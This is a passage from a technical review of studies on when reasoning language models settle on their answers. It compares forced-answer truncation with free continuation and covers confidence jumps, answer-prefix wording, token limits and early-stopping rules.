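Datta and colleagues also used three harder tests: Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions), GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. They report that 32 to 67% of tokens came after the last answer switch in smoothed trajectories, and 16 to 50% in raw ones.

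| Test | Accuracy | Traces that never switch | Switches per trace | Share of tokens after last switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2 → 48.9% | 10.8 → 1.3 | 49.9 → 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5 → 43.8% | 10.9 → 1.5 | 45.7 → 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2 → 27.2% | 14.3 → 2.1 | 16.4 → 32.9% |

Answers settled earliest on Humanity's Last Exam, the test where the model did worst. There, 39.2% of raw traces never switched answers but only 5.2% of answers were correct, so in at least 34% of traces the model held the same wrong answer from start to finish. The model may have had a guess that its reasoning couldn't improve, so early settling doesn't mean that a question was easy for it. Lanham and colleagues suggested something similar for their smallest models.

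On AIME, where the model was usually right, the raw answers settled late, with only 16.4% of tokens left in traces that switched answers. The sample may be very small, because an accuracy of 72.7% is impossible with one attempt at each of the competition's 30 problems but matches 8 correct answers out of 11.

The GPQA-Diamond result is compatible with the low starting point that Boppana and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1. If 35.5% of traces never switch answers, then at least 35.5% of forced answers at the first cut match the final answer. That minimum is only about ten points above the 25% expected by chance with four options.

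A distilled model settled much later under the same last-switch definition. Liu and Wang cut the traces of the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model after every sentence and generated an answer at each cut, always choosing the most probable next token. The settling points clustered near the start on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall. They clustered around 80% of the way through on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and around 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 AIME. Late settling fits the earlier evidence that distilled models answer badly when interrupted. But the model scored only 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond even with its full traces, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured 61% for the same model on the larger GPQA set. Some of the late changes on GPQA-Diamond may therefore reflect trouble with the answer format rather than real changes of answer.

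## Sudden jumps hidden by average curves

In a hypothetical example with ten traces of ten steps each, the forced answer matches the full-trace answer from step 1 onwards in one trace, from step 2 onwards in another, and so on up to step 10. The table shows two of these traces and the average of all ten.

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
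| Trace that jumps at step 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trace that jumps at step 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

No single trace rises gradually, but the average is a straight line with an AOC of 0.5, which makes it look as if the model came a little closer to its answer with every step.

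Psychologists had the same problem with learning curves. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, researchers warned as early as the 1930s against averaging over animals, because the average hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so their average improves smoothly. It also cites the psychologist William Estes, who concluded that an average curve generally can't reveal the shape of the individual curves.

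Agreement can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, even in a single trace. A forced answer either matches or doesn't, so any trace that starts without a match has to jump at some point, even if the model's confidence rose smoothly. Researchers need a measure with intermediate values to tell the two apart.

### Confidence after each sentence

In June 2026, Scalena and colleagues published a study that used the model's confidence in this way. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of multi-step logic puzzles. For each question, they sampled 16 traces from GPT-OSS and 8 from each of the other models.

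They cut each trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning, and added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" with the start of an answer box. The confidence *p*ᵢ is the probability of the most likely next token after *i* sentences. They then set a separate threshold for each trace, midway between its confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the full trace:

threshold = *p*₀ + ½(*p*ₙ − *p*₀)

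If confidence starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. A reading at or below 0.55 counts as no guess. A reading above 0.55 is a final guess if its answer matches the full-trace answer and an intermediate guess otherwise. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

By this definition, the largest rise could lead to a confident intermediate guess instead of the final answer. This seems to be rare, since Scalena and colleagues report that almost all readings after the jump are final guesses. An appendix instead describes the measure as the probability of the first token of the full-trace answer, which would not register a confident guess at a different answer.

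Both versions depend on a single token, and different answers can begin with the same one. In one Qwen3 trace, the final answer 49 began with the token "4", and so did the earlier candidates 420 and 406. The researchers discarded traces where this happened, which removed about 9% of traces overall but 51 of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME.

They also dropped every trace whose question the model had answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The study therefore can't include a flat, high truncation curve. These filters will also have removed most traces that end in a wrong answer.

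### The size and position of the jump

To compare traces, Scalena and colleagues rescaled confidence so that 0 is the level without reasoning and 1 is the level after the full trace. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, most readings were close to 0 or 1. The largest rise in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, over 3,119 traces. If confidence rose evenly, the ratio would be 1.

The filters don't explain this result. They guarantee that confidence in the correct answer rises by at least 0.5 in total, but that rise could come from twenty sentences that each add 0.025. The result covers only the 3,119 traces that passed the filters, about 40% of the 7,883 that the paper lists for this model and test.

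The position of the jump differed most between models. On average, it came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma, depending on the test, and after 43 to 68% for GPT-OSS. Gemma therefore wrote, on average, at least three quarters of its reasoning after the jump.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect in DeepSeek-R1. That effect came largely from questions the model could answer from the start, and Scalena and colleagues removed such questions, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Difficulty may largely determine whether a trace has a jump, while model family may largely determine where the jump occurs.

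If jumps fall at different points in different traces, a curve averaged by position will rise gradually, as in the ten-trace example. DeepSeek-R1's steady climb on GPQA-Diamond could be an average of sudden jumps in individual traces. To avoid this blurring, Scalena and colleagues also aligned the traces at their jumps before averaging. The aligned average always rises at that point, because each trace contributes its largest rise there, even if that rise is noise. The 4.6 ratio and the clustering near 0 and 1 are better evidence that the jumps are real.

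The jumps may also help explain why Datta and colleagues counted about 14 answer switches per trace when GPT-OSS-20B worked on numeric questions at medium effort. Many of those switches could happen before any answer stands out, in the stage that Scalena and colleagues call "no guess".

### Other explanations of a sudden rise

A jump in probability can come from a steadier change in the model's raw scores. With two candidate answers, the probability of one depends on its lead in score over the other, *d*:

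probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose the lead grows by 4 with each sentence, from −6 to −2, 2 and 6. The probability rises from 0.2% to 12%, 88% and 99.8%. The largest rise is about 6.5 times the second largest, although the lead grew by the same amount each time. A steady change over three or four sentences could therefore look like a single step, though an even change over thirty sentences would not produce such a large ratio.

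The jump may also just mark the sentence that states the result, and the same may be true of the late jumps in the distilled models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation, from tasks in which agents choose actions. Of 1,780 explicit mentions of a direction as the answer, 1,751 came after the model had committed to an action, so its preference usually settled before the text named it. But choosing a direction takes less written calculation than solving a competition problem. Comparing each jump on MATH-500 with the first sentence that states the answer would show how often the two coincide.

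In the same agent study, the chance that the preferred action would change by the next reading fell steadily, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. This decline is an average over many decisions, so the preferred action could still have settled suddenly in each one.

Scalena and colleagues also looked for the jump inside the model, training probes on MATH-500 traces to use the activations of recent sentences to distinguish the three stages. The probe for Qwen3-14B counted as detecting 98% of the jumps on held-out MATH-500 traces, but it fired exactly at the jump in only 4% of traces, with a median delay of 19%. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B fired exactly at the jump in 27% of traces, with a median delay of 9%. The probes therefore usually detect that the model has reached its answer, but they provide little evidence about whether it did so in one sentence.

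### Gradual climbs under free continuation

Letting a model continue freely can give different results from forcing it to answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let Qwen3 models continue from each step of a trace 50 times and recorded how many continuations reached the original answer. They used 30 problems from each of six mathematics tests for the models with thinking mode off, and from each of three of those tests for Qwen3-1.7B with it on. A rise in the number of continuations reaching the original answer counted as sudden if a single step accounted for at least half of it.

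When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and got the answer wrong, it reached that answer gradually in 59% of traces and suddenly in 24%. With thinking switched off, the three model sizes reached wrong answers gradually in 39 to 46% of traces and suddenly in 48 to 56%.

These figures don't directly contradict the 4.6 ratio, because the filters in Scalena and colleagues' study mostly removed wrong answers. The long traces also have hundreds of steps, so a single step is less likely to account for half the total rise. Some still contain large jumps. In one geometry trace, a step that uncovered a sign error raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52% to 94%, while an earlier step with similar wording left that chance unchanged.

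The same model can look different under the two methods. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on puzzles and measured how many continuations ended in the solution that the original trace reached. In the median trace, this share first reached 90% when the reasoning was 80% complete. The share rose over much of the trace, with one jump where the model first tried out an assignment.

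The methods measure different quantities, which *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines separately. One is the probability that an answer forced now would be correct, and the other is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. They coincide only at the end of the trace. Suppose a model always gets a long multiplication right when it writes out the working and never otherwise. The probability for the final answer is 1 from the start, while that for the forced answer stays at 0 until the working is complete and then jumps to 1.

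Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces in which most continuations were correct from the first step, from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation included the rest of the model's reasoning, so the result shows that the model would reliably solve these problems, not that it already had the answers.

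### Intermediate guesses

Some traces pass through other answers before the jump. In GPT-OSS-20B's MATH-500 traces, the model gave these intermediate guesses an average probability of 0.69. Traces with at least one such guess were more than twice as long as traces that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). Scalena and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning before the jump is meaningful, because the model considers a hypothesis and then revises it.

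The number of guesses depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 4,366 MATH-500 traces in the length comparison, 11% had no intermediate guess when every differing answer counted as one, and 59% had none when the answer also had to pass the confidence threshold. The link with length was also weaker under the stricter count, with a median of 428 tokens for traces without a guess and 609 for traces with one.

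Longer traces also have more readings, and so more stray answers, which alone could explain the link. On AIME, where trace lengths varied greatly from problem to problem, the researchers found no significant relationship.

Separate traces for the same problem tended to produce the same guesses. The median overlap was 0.71, measured as the number of guesses two traces shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Partial results would repeat this often, unlike random noise. In one of Gemma's AIME traces, the intermediate "guess" was 21 and the final answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. The 21 looks like a piece of the calculation, which fits Dalton's warning about interrupted sums. Some of the other apparent changes of answer may also be partial results.

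### Altering numbers before and after the jump

If the text after the jump doesn't influence the answer, errors in it shouldn't lower accuracy. Scalena and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. They randomly picked a share of the numbers in part of a trace, shifted each up or down by 1 to 5, and forced a new answer.

One condition kept only the text up to the jump and altered numbers in that text. The other kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the jump. The table gives the share of runs in which the new answer still matched the original full-trace answer.

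| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the jump, later text removed | Altered after the jump, whole trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the jump did far more damage than errors after it. The unaltered text up to the jump reproduced the original answer in every retained trace, so the later text was not necessary for that answer.

Some of the loss before the jump may come from copying. Suppose the shortened trace states its result as a number only once, and the model copies it. Altering 20% of the numbers would then change the answer in 20% of runs, which would account for about half of the observed 39-point loss. Altering 50% would account for 50 of the 73 points lost. The rest would have to come from errors elsewhere in the working.

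The two conditions differ in how much of the original text the model could use, as well as in where the errors came. The researchers removed all the later text when the errors came before the jump, including any passage that restated or rechecked the answer, but they kept the original working when the errors came after it. A fairer comparison would include a third condition, with errors before the jump and the later text left intact. If the model often recovered the answer, the later text would have an effect that researchers can't detect with the two existing conditions.

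Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, provide evidence that this can happen. Their method, which Scalena and colleagues adapted, alters a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered. Each time, they measure how much the altered step changes the model's confidence in its original answer. They then average the sizes of the two effects:

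step score = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a step checks a result that the trace has already derived. If the derivation is intact, altering the check lowers confidence only from 0.98 to 0.97, an effect of 0.01. If the derivation contains errors, altering the check lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.20, an effect of 0.60. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.305, even though the check looks useless when the derivation is intact. Altering only the text after the jump measures just the 0.01 effect.

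Zhao and colleagues found that a model followed an intact check and recovered the right answer in one trace with altered earlier numbers, but ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer in another. Most steps had little effect. For a 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, which fits the idea that a few sentences matter far more than the rest. But influential steps and steps with almost no effect alternated within a trace, and later steps scored higher on average. This doesn't fit a single boundary after which nothing matters.

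### Whether the later text has no effect

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, a philosophical term for something that accompanies a process without influencing it. Their results don't support the word in its strict sense. When they altered half of the numbers after the jump, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text. The answer stayed the same when the text was unaltered, but this would also happen if the model used the text to check its answer and found no error.

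The researchers removed the later text, which supports the narrower claim that, in the traces they kept, the model could give its eventual answer without anything it wrote after the jump. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the later text might still adjust the model's confidence or help it respond to follow-up questions, effects that a forced answer would not reveal.

Scalena and colleagues also counted the sentences before and after the jump that had a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. These sentences were about equally common on both sides, so such a word doesn't reliably show that the answer is still unsettled. By contrast, Boppana and colleagues found about half as many reconsiderations per step in traces where the model was confident throughout. But Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same trace, while Boppana and colleagues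 compared different traces, so harder questions could account for the difference they found.

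## When a forced answer misreads the model

In a truncation curve, each forced answer stands for what the model had worked out by that cut. If a model handles the interruption badly, its forced answer can make it look undecided when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in their smallest distilled models, where a probe predicted the final answer better than a forced answer did. In April 2026, Wang and Zhu argued that the problem is general and that models have an answer well before they can state it on demand.

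### Two readings of the same cut

Wang and Zhu collected traces from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with thinking mode on and off, and from GPT-OSS-120B. They cut every trace at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, and took two measurements at each cut.

To force an answer, they added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of an answer box, then let the model fill in the box with its most probable tokens. For the second reading, they let the model continue freely from the same cut eight times and calculated

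free-continuation score = correct continuations / 8

If six of the eight continuations are correct, the score is 0.75. Both readings compare answers with the correct one, so neither measures agreement with the model's own full-trace answer. The table gives the results at the 10% cut.

| Model | MATH-500, free | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, free | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
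| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

Wang and Zhu call the difference between the two readings the detection–extraction gap. On MATH-500 it is 41 points for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and 70 points for GPT-OSS-120B. It shrinks as the cut moves later in the trace, to about 5 points at 70%. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B's forced answers scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so some may not have been usable letters.

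In one of Wang and Zhu's examples, Qwen3-32B had to add up 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form fifty pairs that each come to −1, so the total is −50. All eight continuations from the 10% cut reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. The other example defines *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))). Here *f*(1) = 2, *f*(2) = 4, *f*(4) = 16 and *f*(16) = 65,536, whose square root is 256. All eight continuations reached 256, but the forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe this 4 as *f*(1), but it is *f*(*f*(1)), the result of the second step.

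These two errors probably have different causes. The 4 looks like a partial result from an unfinished calculation, the problem Dalton warned about with interrupted sums. The missing minus sign is harder to explain that way, because the forced answer was still 50 with 80% of the trace in place. By then the model had very likely worked out the sum, so the error may come from how the prompt elicited the answer.

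Wang and Zhu also sorted the 208 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve if it continued reasoning from the 10% cut but not if it had to answer at once. They classed 59% of the forced answers as premature outputs of one or two characters, 30% as intermediate values, and 11% as sign errors or similar near misses. The largest class is hard to interpret because many correct answers on MATH-500 are just as short, and so are the wrong answers in both examples.

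### A bound that restates the gap

Wang and Zhu's explanation is that the added sentence pushes the model away from what it would otherwise have written. They express this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let *P* be the distribution of answers under free continuation and *Q* the distribution under forcing. Then

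*d*(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all events *A*

gap = *P*(correct) − *Q*(correct) ≤ *d*(*P*, *Q*)

The second line follows from the first because "the answer is correct" is one of the events *A*, and the difference on one event can't exceed the largest difference.

The bound is valid, but it only restates the gap. A 41-point gap means the two distributions are at least 0.41 apart, whatever caused the difference. In the earlier example of a model that can do long multiplication only by writing it out, the distance is 1 before the model starts its working, however well the researcher words the request.

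Wang and Zhu also tested whether answer prompts that cause a larger shift produce larger gaps. They ranked five prompts by expected shift, and the gaps followed that order exactly. But they judged the expected shifts qualitatively and didn't measure the shift independently. The distances listed beside the expected shifts are the same numbers as the gaps.

### What a free continuation measures

Each continuation includes further reasoning, as in Du and colleagues' experiment, so a successful one shows only that the model can still solve the problem from that point.

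Wang and Zhu's own appendices support this objection. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B's continuations from the 10% cut were about as long as the remainder of the original traces, averaging 2,276 tokens compared with 2,163.

They also had the model start over without any of the trace. On the problems it could solve, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored 87.6% without the trace and 89.0% when continuing from the 10% cut. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth of the trace added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model. At this cut, then, the free-continuation score mostly measures whether the model can solve the problem at all. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which is a majority vote over eight attempts and so usually beats a typical single attempt.

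Wang and Zhu read the small difference as consistent with a partial trace that already encodes the answer. But if the score hardly changes without the partial trace, it is weak evidence about what that trace contains. Another of their tests has the same problem. They replaced 30% of the tokens in the first tenth of the trace with random ones, and the score on 50 problems fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They concluded that the answer was deeply embedded, but a model that solved the problem without using the damaged text would produce the same result.

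In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model read the first part of a stronger model's trace and then either answer at once or continue reasoning. They used three writers, four readers and ten successive cuts. In the AIME cases where the writer was right and the reader became right at some cut, readers who had to answer at once gave 94.5% of their first correct answers only after the trace had stated the answer. When readers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point.

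The readers reached their answers by continuing traces they had not written, so they can't have already had an answer from their own earlier reasoning that they hadn't stated. Some of the 88% must be problems the readers could solve unaided, since they scored between 16% and 46% on AIME with their own traces. The 94.5% may also be slightly high, because any appearance of the right number in the trace counted as stating the answer.

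On MMLU-Pro, 64% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the readers often knew it already. The two methods should therefore differ less where there is little to work out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example from forecasting. Forced answers with no trace matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of the main test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. The study calls forcing a "near-exact proxy" for one model's committed answer, which overstates the match, since a third of the answers differ. Still, reasoning made far less difference in forecasting than it does in competition mathematics.

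Most of the gap on mathematics problems therefore seems to arise because the model hasn't finished working out the answer. In those cases, a wrong forced answer accurately reflects the model's progress.

### The wording of the answer prefix

Some of the gap between forced and free-continuation accuracy comes from the measurement. Wang and Zhu tried five answer prompts on 100 MATH-500 problems, all at the 10% cut. Depending on the prompt, Qwen3-32B's forced accuracy in thinking mode ranged from 5% to 41%, compared with 80% under free continuation. GPT-OSS-120B's ranged from 0% to 26%, compared with 94%.

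The gap appears under all five prompts, which rules out format as the only cause. But its size depends heavily on the prompt, ranging from 39 to 75 points for Qwen3-32B. The result therefore doesn't support their claim that the gap isn't sensitive to format. Prompts that opened an answer box generally worked best and a request for a bare number worked worst, presumably because these models learned to put mathematical answers in a box. Mo and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they compared two wordings at the same truncation points.

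Wang and Zhu's formula for the forced answer has no end-of-thinking token, whereas Datta and colleagues insert one before the answer prefix. If Wang and Zhu's experiments followed the formula, the models had to state a final answer while still in the reasoning section of their output. That could lower forced accuracy, though nobody has compared forced answers with and without the token on the same traces.

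### Several figures for one cut

Wang and Zhu give at least six figures for free continuation by Qwen3-32B in thinking mode at the 10% cut on MATH-500.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 70% | Problems with at least six correct continuations out of eight |
| 75% | The score in the comparison with GPQA-Diamond |
| 80% | The 100 problems used to compare answer prompts |
| 82% | How often continuation "recovers the correct answer", from the diagram of the method |
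| 89% | Only the problems the model could solve |
| 91% | 50 problems from a run with more closely spaced cuts |

Most of these figures differ because they cover different problems or count success differently, but the headline gap depends on which one is used. With a forced accuracy of 34%, the gap is 36 points using the first figure and 41 using the second. The list of distances in the appendix implies a gap of 54 points.

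In the abstract, Wang and Zhu write that forcing fails on 42% of the problems that free continuation can solve from the 10% cut, but the 208 failures are 42% of all 500 problems. If free continuation could solve 70% of the problems, or 350, from that cut, forcing failed on about 59% of those.

### Thinking mode on and off

Qwen3's two modes use the same network, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing two separate models. Wang and Zhu conclude that the model commits earlier in thinking mode. They report that Qwen3-32B could reliably reach the correct answer after 25% of the trace with thinking on and 39% with it off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 27% and 48%.

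The order reverses when the two points are measured in tokens. Qwen3-32B's traces averaged 2,878 tokens with thinking on and 698 with it off, so the points fall at roughly 720 and 270 tokens. The criterion was also stricter with thinking off, requiring seven of the eight continuations to be correct instead of six. Percentages are a poor basis for comparing traces that differ fourfold in length, because truncating at 10% leaves the model about 290 tokens with thinking on and 70 with it off.

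It is also unclear whether thinking mode widens the gap. Wang and Zhu predicted a larger early gap with thinking on, because the model has more half-finished work at that stage. The main results support this on GPQA-Diamond, where the 32-billion-parameter model's gap is 39 points with thinking on and 25 with it off. On MATH-500, the gap is smaller with thinking on, at 41 points against 47, and it remains smaller when each gap is divided by the free-continuation score. But the distances in the appendix are larger with thinking on, at 54 points against 41.

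### Token limits

Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH-500 is also surprising. With its full traces, it scored 82% in thinking mode and 91% in non-thinking mode, although thinking mode is meant to improve performance on such problems. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 97.2% for the same model and test in thinking mode.

A limit on output length could explain the difference, because a trace that reaches the limit before the model has answered counts as wrong. If the model gets 97.2% of its finished traces right, an accuracy of 82% would require about 16% of the traces to hit the limit (1 − 82/97.2). Wang and Zhu's summary of their settings gives a limit of 64 tokens for forced answers but doesn't state one for full traces, so readers can't check this.

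Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, show how large the effect can be. They gave Qwen3-8B at most 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem. It scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. In thinking mode, 37.4% of the responses finished within the limit, and 99.0% of those were correct. Among the rest, 31.8% were correct. Weighting the two groups gives the overall score:

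0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

On MATH-500, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking mode scored 54.8% and non-thinking mode scored 68.4%. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also found that scores were lower with thinking mode in three of six tests, and attributed most of the decline to unfinished traces.

Two of Wang and Zhu's results suggest that a token limit isn't the whole explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with thinking on (81% against 79%), although those traces averaged more than 6,000 tokens. Any limit that cut off many MATH-500 traces must have been lower than the one for GPQA. They also found 29 MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer during its trace and later replaced it. But those are only 5.8% of the test, too few to account for the 14-point gap between Qwen3-8B's scores with thinking on and off.

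Free continuations may also have been affected by their length limit, which was twice the length of the remaining trace. At the 90% cut, the average MATH-500 trace from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode has about 290 tokens left, so a continuation would have to finish within about 580. One long recheck could exceed that, which might explain some of the late drop in the free-continuation score. Wang and Zhu attribute the drop to later reasoning disturbing an answer the model had already reached.

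Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, caught a limit like this before publication. Jo was trying to reproduce in Qwen3-8B an error first seen in a Claude model. The error occurs on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. Models usually recommend walking, but the right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there.

In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to help. The model recommended walking in 45–95% of attempts, depending on the system prompt, compared with 85–100% with thinking off. Jo then read the 35 thinking-mode responses that contained no recommendation and found that the limit had cut off 31 of them mid-reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, and the thinking-mode rate also rose to 85–100%.

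The bias ran opposite to the one suspected on MATH-500. Researchers measuring accuracy count an unfinished response as a failure, but Jo was counting a particular mistake, which a response with no answer can't contain.

### Reasoning after the end-of-thinking token

Many experiments rely on the end-of-thinking token to stop the reasoning, but it doesn't always work. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the token partway through traces from four models, at points where one of two automatic methods indicated that the model was ready to answer. They then counted how often the model wrote a second end-of-thinking token, a sign that it had kept reasoning after the first.

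Averaged over five tests, this happened in 34% of QwQ-32B's responses with one method and 23% with the other. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, the rates were 16% and 28%. Qwen3-14B and the smallest distilled model stayed below 3%. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model's MATH-500 traces, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning by itself. It was rare when the early stop removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but rose to about 40% when the stop removed more than nine tenths.

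The extra text looked like ordinary reasoning and contained nearly all the uses of "wait". With one of the stopping methods, its median length was 836 tokens on MATH-500 and 4,674 on AIME. If a researcher inserts only the closing token and lets the model write its reply, the forced answer may contain thousands of tokens of new reasoning, and the truncation curve will rise too early. An answer prefix prevents this, but a model that would have kept reasoning may then put an unfinished result in the answer slot.

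Koh and colleagues also strengthened the inserted token's effect by increasing the model's attention to it during answering. Of the 99 MATH-500 responses in which the distilled model had continued reasoning, it still did so in only 19%. Accuracy across all 99 fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had been contributing to the answers.

Training may explain why Qwen3-14B stops more reliably. Alibaba trained Qwen3's non-thinking mode on examples with an empty reasoning block, where the answer comes straight after the closing token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the ability to answer from incomplete reasoning then emerged without explicit training. QwQ-32B may handle interruption less well, which could partly explain why its curves moved more than Qwen3-32B's in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results.

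### Measurements that change the mechanism

A test can also change how a model uses its trace. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, based on experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 traces with identical wording and altered one number at a time. For example, in a trace that adds 111 and 435, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model wrote 641 next or kept the original 541.

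On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detected the error and switched to another source for the answer, although the result would usually be taken to mean that the written steps often don't matter. When they let the model continue after an alteration, it explicitly corrected the error in 73% of a sample of 60 traces.

To test whether a model ignores an altered number because its attention shifts away from that number, researchers recorded how the model distributed its attention across unaltered traces and imposed the same pattern on altered ones. The model then followed the altered number more often. Making the change inside the network's middle layers, after the early layers had processed the original text, had a similar effect. A step can therefore contribute to the answer in normal use but seem irrelevant when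 someone alters it.

This finding applies most directly to experiments that alter the trace, such as Lanham and colleagues' planted mistakes and Scalena and colleagues' changed numbers. An unchanged answer in those tests could mean that the model worked around the error. Truncation adds no false statement for the model to detect, but suddenly requesting an answer is also an intervention. Kang and colleagues tested only simple addition, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to longer traces.

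### Practical checks

Using several answer prefixes is the easiest safeguard. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses two that serve the same purpose but are worded differently, and Wang and Zhu's results suggest including at least one in the format the model learned in training. If a curve's shape changes with the prefix, readers can conclude little from the differences between its early points.

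Recording probabilities as well as answers also helps, because it reveals near-ties. Wang and Zhu's comparison can miss them because it compares a single most probable answer with the average of eight sampled continuations. *Thought Anchors* avoids this by sampling 100 forced answers before and after each sentence and measuring how much their distribution changes. Sentences that carried out calculations caused the largest changes. *Thought Anchors* notes that earlier sentences may already have determined those calculations, so even a full distribution may not show which sentence set the direction of the reasoning.

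A no-reasoning baseline should be measured in the same way as the result it is compared with. For a truncation curve, the baseline is the answer the model gives with no reasoning, and a score below chance points to a problem with the format. For free continuations, the baseline is a set of complete attempts from the question alone, scored in the same way as the continuations.

Token limits need a separate check. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the limit, the distribution of output lengths, the share of outputs that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop generation. It also recommends counting reasoning and answer tokens separately. In one of its runs, Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens per question and used all of them for reasoning. Its answers averaged zero tokens, and it scored 8.4%.

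## Whether reasoning can stop once the answer settles

If a trace's answer has settled, deleting the rest of the trace should not reduce accuracy. Researchers test this by stopping traces early and comparing the number of tokens saved with the number of correct answers lost.

The result depends on how the stopping point is chosen. Hindsight stopping cuts a complete trace at the point where the answer settled. By definition this never changes the answer, so it only measures how much of the trace comes after that point. A live rule stops the model while it is still writing, usually at the first sign of a stable answer, and can do so before the answer has settled.

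### The same traces with and without hindsight

In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tried both kinds of stopping on the same traces from Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Each trace had a limit of about 32,000 thinking tokens and a forced answer every 2,048. The live rules stopped as soon as two or three consecutive forced answers agreed. The hard set had 1,276 problems from mathematics competitions, the harder part of the MATH test and a graduate-level question set. The broader set had 2,275 problems in mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and code. The table gives tokens as a share of those in the full traces, and changes in accuracy in points.

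| Problems | Full-trace accuracy | Hindsight | Three answers agree | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set | 73.2% | 44% of tokens, no change | 45% of tokens, −9.2 | 30% of tokens, −13.7 |
| Broader set | 85.5% | 35% of tokens, no change | 56% of tokens, −2.4 | 40% of tokens, −4.5 |

On the hard set, the three-answer rule used almost exactly as many tokens as hindsight stopping but lost 9.2 points. It removed about the right amount of text overall but cut some traces too early and others too late.

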